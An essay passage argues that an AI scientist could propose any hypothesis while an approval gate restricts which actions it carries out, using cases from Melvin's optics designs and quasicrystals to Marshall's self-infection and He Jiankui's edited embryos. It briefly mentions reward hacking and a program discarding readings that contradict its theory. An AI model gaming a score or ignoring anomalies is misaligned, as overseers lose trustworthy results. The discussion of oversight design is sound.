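Melvin also produced a result that seemed impossible. Krenn had given it two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a state with ten. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that it took him and Zeilinger several days to understand why. In the new design, all four photons could come from the same crystal, and the extra dimension came from the uncertainty about which crystal had emitted them. Leonard Mandel's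 group had used a similar trick in the early 1990s, but Krenn had never heard of it, and nobody had applied it to this kind of entanglement.

A bug or a reward hack can also produce a score above the supposed maximum. Krenn and Zeilinger could tell the difference because Melvin calculates with symbols that people can read, so they could follow the photons through the design. The explanation then led them to an unexpected link with graph theory, which people have used to derive further experiments.

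Restricting execution would not have hindered discovery here. A laboratory could have approved the components and power levels once and allowed any arrangement of them. A wrong design would have wasted months of bench work, which is a budgeting concern. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) notes that researchers have since carried out many such designs.

### A forbidden symmetry

The discovery of quasicrystals did not start with a proposal. In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman was studying rapidly cooled alloys of aluminium and manganese at the US National Bureau of Standards. He passed an electron beam through a sample, a standard technique, and saw a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same when rotated by 36 degrees.

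Sharp diffraction spots were taken as the sign of a crystal, then defined as a solid whose atoms repeat at regular intervals. But no repeating pattern can look the same after a turn of 36 degrees. To see why, suppose that a turn by an angle θ leaves a flat repeating pattern unchanged. In coordinates based on the pattern's repeat steps, the turn is a two-by-two matrix of whole numbers, so its diagonal entries add up to a whole number. That sum is 2 cos θ in any coordinates. For 36 degrees it is about 1.618, which is not a whole number. Apart from a full turn, only turns of 60, 90, 120 and 180 degrees are possible.

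Crystallographers therefore expected an ordinary explanation. Normal crystals that have grown together at different angles, called twins, can imitate a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman looked for twins and found none. The head of his research group gave him a textbook to read and later asked him to leave the group. A journal rejected his first paper, and he published the result only in November 1984, with three colleagues. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, continued to argue for years that twins explained the result.

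Other laboratories soon reproduced the pattern, but many crystallographers trusted X-rays more than electrons, and X-rays needed larger samples. By 1987 researchers had grown large enough crystals, and the X-ray patterns persuaded most of the doubters. The theorem still held, because it applies only to repeating arrangements, and the atoms in these solids are ordered but do not repeat. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal to include such solids. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

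Shechtman's measurements would all have passed a check on actions. For an AI scientist, the danger would have been in interpreting the pattern afterwards. A program that discards readings that contradict its theory would have dismissed the discovery as an instrument error, and an approver who demanded a likely explanation before paying for more microscope time might have ended the work.

### Drinking the bacteria

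Barry Marshall's best-known experiment broke with precedent in act. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, and believed bacteria could not thrive in the stomach. Marshall and the pathologist Robin Warren, working in Perth, Australia, suspected that a spiral bacterium, now known as *Helicobacter pylori*, was the cause.

Marshall and Warren already had substantial evidence. In *Unidentified Curved Bacilli in the Stomach of Patients with Gastritis and Peptic Ulceration* (1984), they examined samples from 100 patients and found the bacteria in 58, including almost all of those with ulcers or active inflammation of the stomach. But this did not show whether the bacteria inflamed the stomach or settled where it was already inflamed. Marshall tried to infect piglets to find out, but failed.

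In 1984 he drank a culture of the bacteria without asking an ethics committee. An examination beforehand had found his stomach healthy, and he had chosen a strain that an antibiotic could kill in the laboratory. Within about a week he was vomiting. A stomach sample taken on the tenth day contained the bacteria and showed clear inflammation, which had largely gone by the fourteenth day.

Marshall's result made it much more plausible that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach. But he was the only subject and never developed an ulcer, so the result couldn't establish that the bacteria cause ulcers.

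Better evidence on ulcers came from treating people who were already ill. Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988), in *Prospective Double-Blind Trial of Duodenal Ulcer Relapse after Eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, followed 100 infected patients with ulcers of the duodenum, just below the stomach. They randomly assigned patients to treatments, some much better than others at clearing the bacteria. Within a year, 84% of healed ulcers came back where the infection persisted, compared with 21% where treatment cleared it. The researchers could not randomly assign who would be cured, so this comparison is weaker evidence than one between treatments. But it bears directly on ulcers, and the study exposed no healthy person to the bacteria.

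So a slower route existed, and doctors needed its results anyway. Marshall's act may have drawn attention to the hypothesis and helped start the trials, though nobody can measure by how much. The experiment was also more dangerous than he could have known. Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, repeated it on himself and remained infected for years. In 1994 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the bacterium as a cause of cancer in humans.

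An AI scientist free to propose anything but restricted in what it carries out could have suggested the whole hypothesis and every way of testing it. A careful approval process would have blocked drinking the culture and allowed the treatment trial. Marshall's main defence was that he risked only himself, which an AI scientist could not claim because someone else would have to drink the culture.

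### Bold plans and a pause

Biologists faced a more general version of this choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread. Berg could not rule out harm, so he postponed the experiment.

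In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They did not ask anyone to stop thinking about such experiments or publishing ideas for them.

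About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Some of the containment was physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and some was biological, using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and gradually relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

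This is close to the arrangement for AI scientists. The proposals stayed bold, but people limited what they did, and those limits gave them a reason to invent safer methods. The restraint delayed some laboratories by months and others by a few years. The feared accidents never happened, but it is unknown whether the precautions prevented them or there was never any danger.

The pause succeeded partly because only a few laboratories could do the work and most of their leaders knew one another. An AI scientist running in thousands of copies would need a firmer constraint than a letter.

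### The edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had edited when they were embryos. Most strains of HIV use the protein this gene encodes to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, and the stated aim was to make the children resistant to it.

Starting a pregnancy with edited embryos broke with precedent, although the idea behind the edit was not new. Doctors had already edited CCR5 in patients' own blood cells, where any error would affect only the patient, and other researchers had tried similar edits in human embryos that nobody would implant.

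The medical case for editing the girls' genes was very weak. Clinics can already prevent infection from the father by separating sperm from the surrounding fluid, and He Jiankui's team did this too. According to the data he presented, neither girl had the natural gene variant known to protect people. The edits had instead produced changes whose effects nobody had studied in humans, and one girl kept an unaltered copy of the gene. The editing could also have caused unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA. Any harm could last for life and pass to their children, and the girls could not consent to the risk.

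The experiment was also not a good way to learn, because tests on embryos that were never implanted could have measured how accurate the edits were without creating a patient. Chinese investigators concluded that the ethical approval was forged, and in December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

Marshall and He Jiankui both did what no one had done before, and both avoided proper review. A rule based only on novelty would treat them alike, but their acts differed in who bore the risk, how reversible the harm was and how much could be learned. An approval process can assess all three before anyone acts, even if no one knows yet whether the hypothesis is true.

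### The failures nobody remembers

Famous cases are a biased sample. People tell Marshall's story because he was right. In 1885 Daniel Carrión, a medical student in Peru, injected himself with material from a patient's skin lesion to study the disease, and died of it. He is a hero in Peru but little known elsewhere. An AI scientist that learned about bold acts mainly from famous successes would greatly overrate such acts.

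Mathematics has the same problem in a milder form. In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Wood warns that a published success leaves out the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from models that were run on whole lists of problems and solved some of them. OpenAI found the disproof this way, while testing its model on a collection of Erdős's problems.

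Studies of large numbers of papers give a better idea of how often unusual research succeeds. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of journals in each paper's list of references and calculated

z = (observed − expected)/σ,

where "observed" is how often the two journals appear together across the literature, "expected" is how often they would do so if citations were shuffled at random, and σ is the standard deviation of that random number. A negative z marks an unusual pair. They judged how conventional a paper was by its median z, and whether it contained a streak of novelty by the z at its tenth percentile. A hit was a paper among the 5% most cited of its field and year.

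| Share of papers that became hits | With a streak of unusual pairs | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The papers most likely to become hits added something unusual to a largely conventional base. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture resembles them, since it applied well-known number theory to a problem in geometry. But even in this group, more than 90% of papers were not hits. The data also exclude unpublished work, and citations measure attention, which can come from critics, as it did for Shechtman.

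In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) built a network of chemicals from millions of biomedical abstracts and classified each paper by whether it repeated a known link between two chemicals or made a new one. Papers that made new links were rarer and more likely to become highly cited. On average, however, the extra citations did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. The researchers suggest that scientists take this risk for a chance at exceptional recognition, and they found that winners of major prizes had taken it more often.

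An invented example shows how this could change for an AI scientist. Suppose a conventional project yields a paper worth 10 units in 90% of cases, and a risky one yields a paper worth 20 units in 30% of cases. If each takes a year, the conventional project is better, with an expected value of 9 against 6. Now suppose a test can show within an hour whether a risky idea works, and only the successful ideas go on to take a year. Finding a project worth 20 would then take about three hours of testing on average. When failures take so little time, it makes sense to try many more unlikely ideas.

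That calculation works for proofs, programs and safe experiments, where a failed attempt wastes computing time or materials, but not for acts that can injure people. If an AI scientist suggested a hundred experiments like He Jiankui's, and all were carried out and one led to a cure, the other ninety-nine would still have put patients at risk.

The table compares the cases. Its last column describes what a gate that judges only the safety of actions would probably have done.

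| Case | What was new | Who could check it | Cost of an error | Free proposals, restricted execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof, 2026 | Idea | Experts in number theory, within days | Experts' time | Allows it |
| Jacobian counterexample, 2026 | Idea | Anyone with algebra software, and proof checkers | Minutes | Allows it |
| Melvin's quantum experiments, from 2014 | Idea | The simulator, then an optics laboratory | Months at the bench | Allows it |
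| Quasicrystals, 1982 | Idea, prompted by a routine measurement | Other laboratories, though the dispute lasted years | Time and reputation | Allows it, if the system reports the anomaly |
| Marshall's drink, 1984 | Act | Marshall's doctors, for one person | A lasting infection and a raised risk of cancer | Allows the hypothesis, refuses the drink, approves a treatment trial |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Idea and act | Nobody in advance | Possibly an outbreak | Delays the riskiest experiments until containment is ready |
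| Edited embryos, 2018 | Act | Nobody before the births | Lifelong, heritable harm to children | Allows discussion and laboratory tests, refuses the pregnancy |
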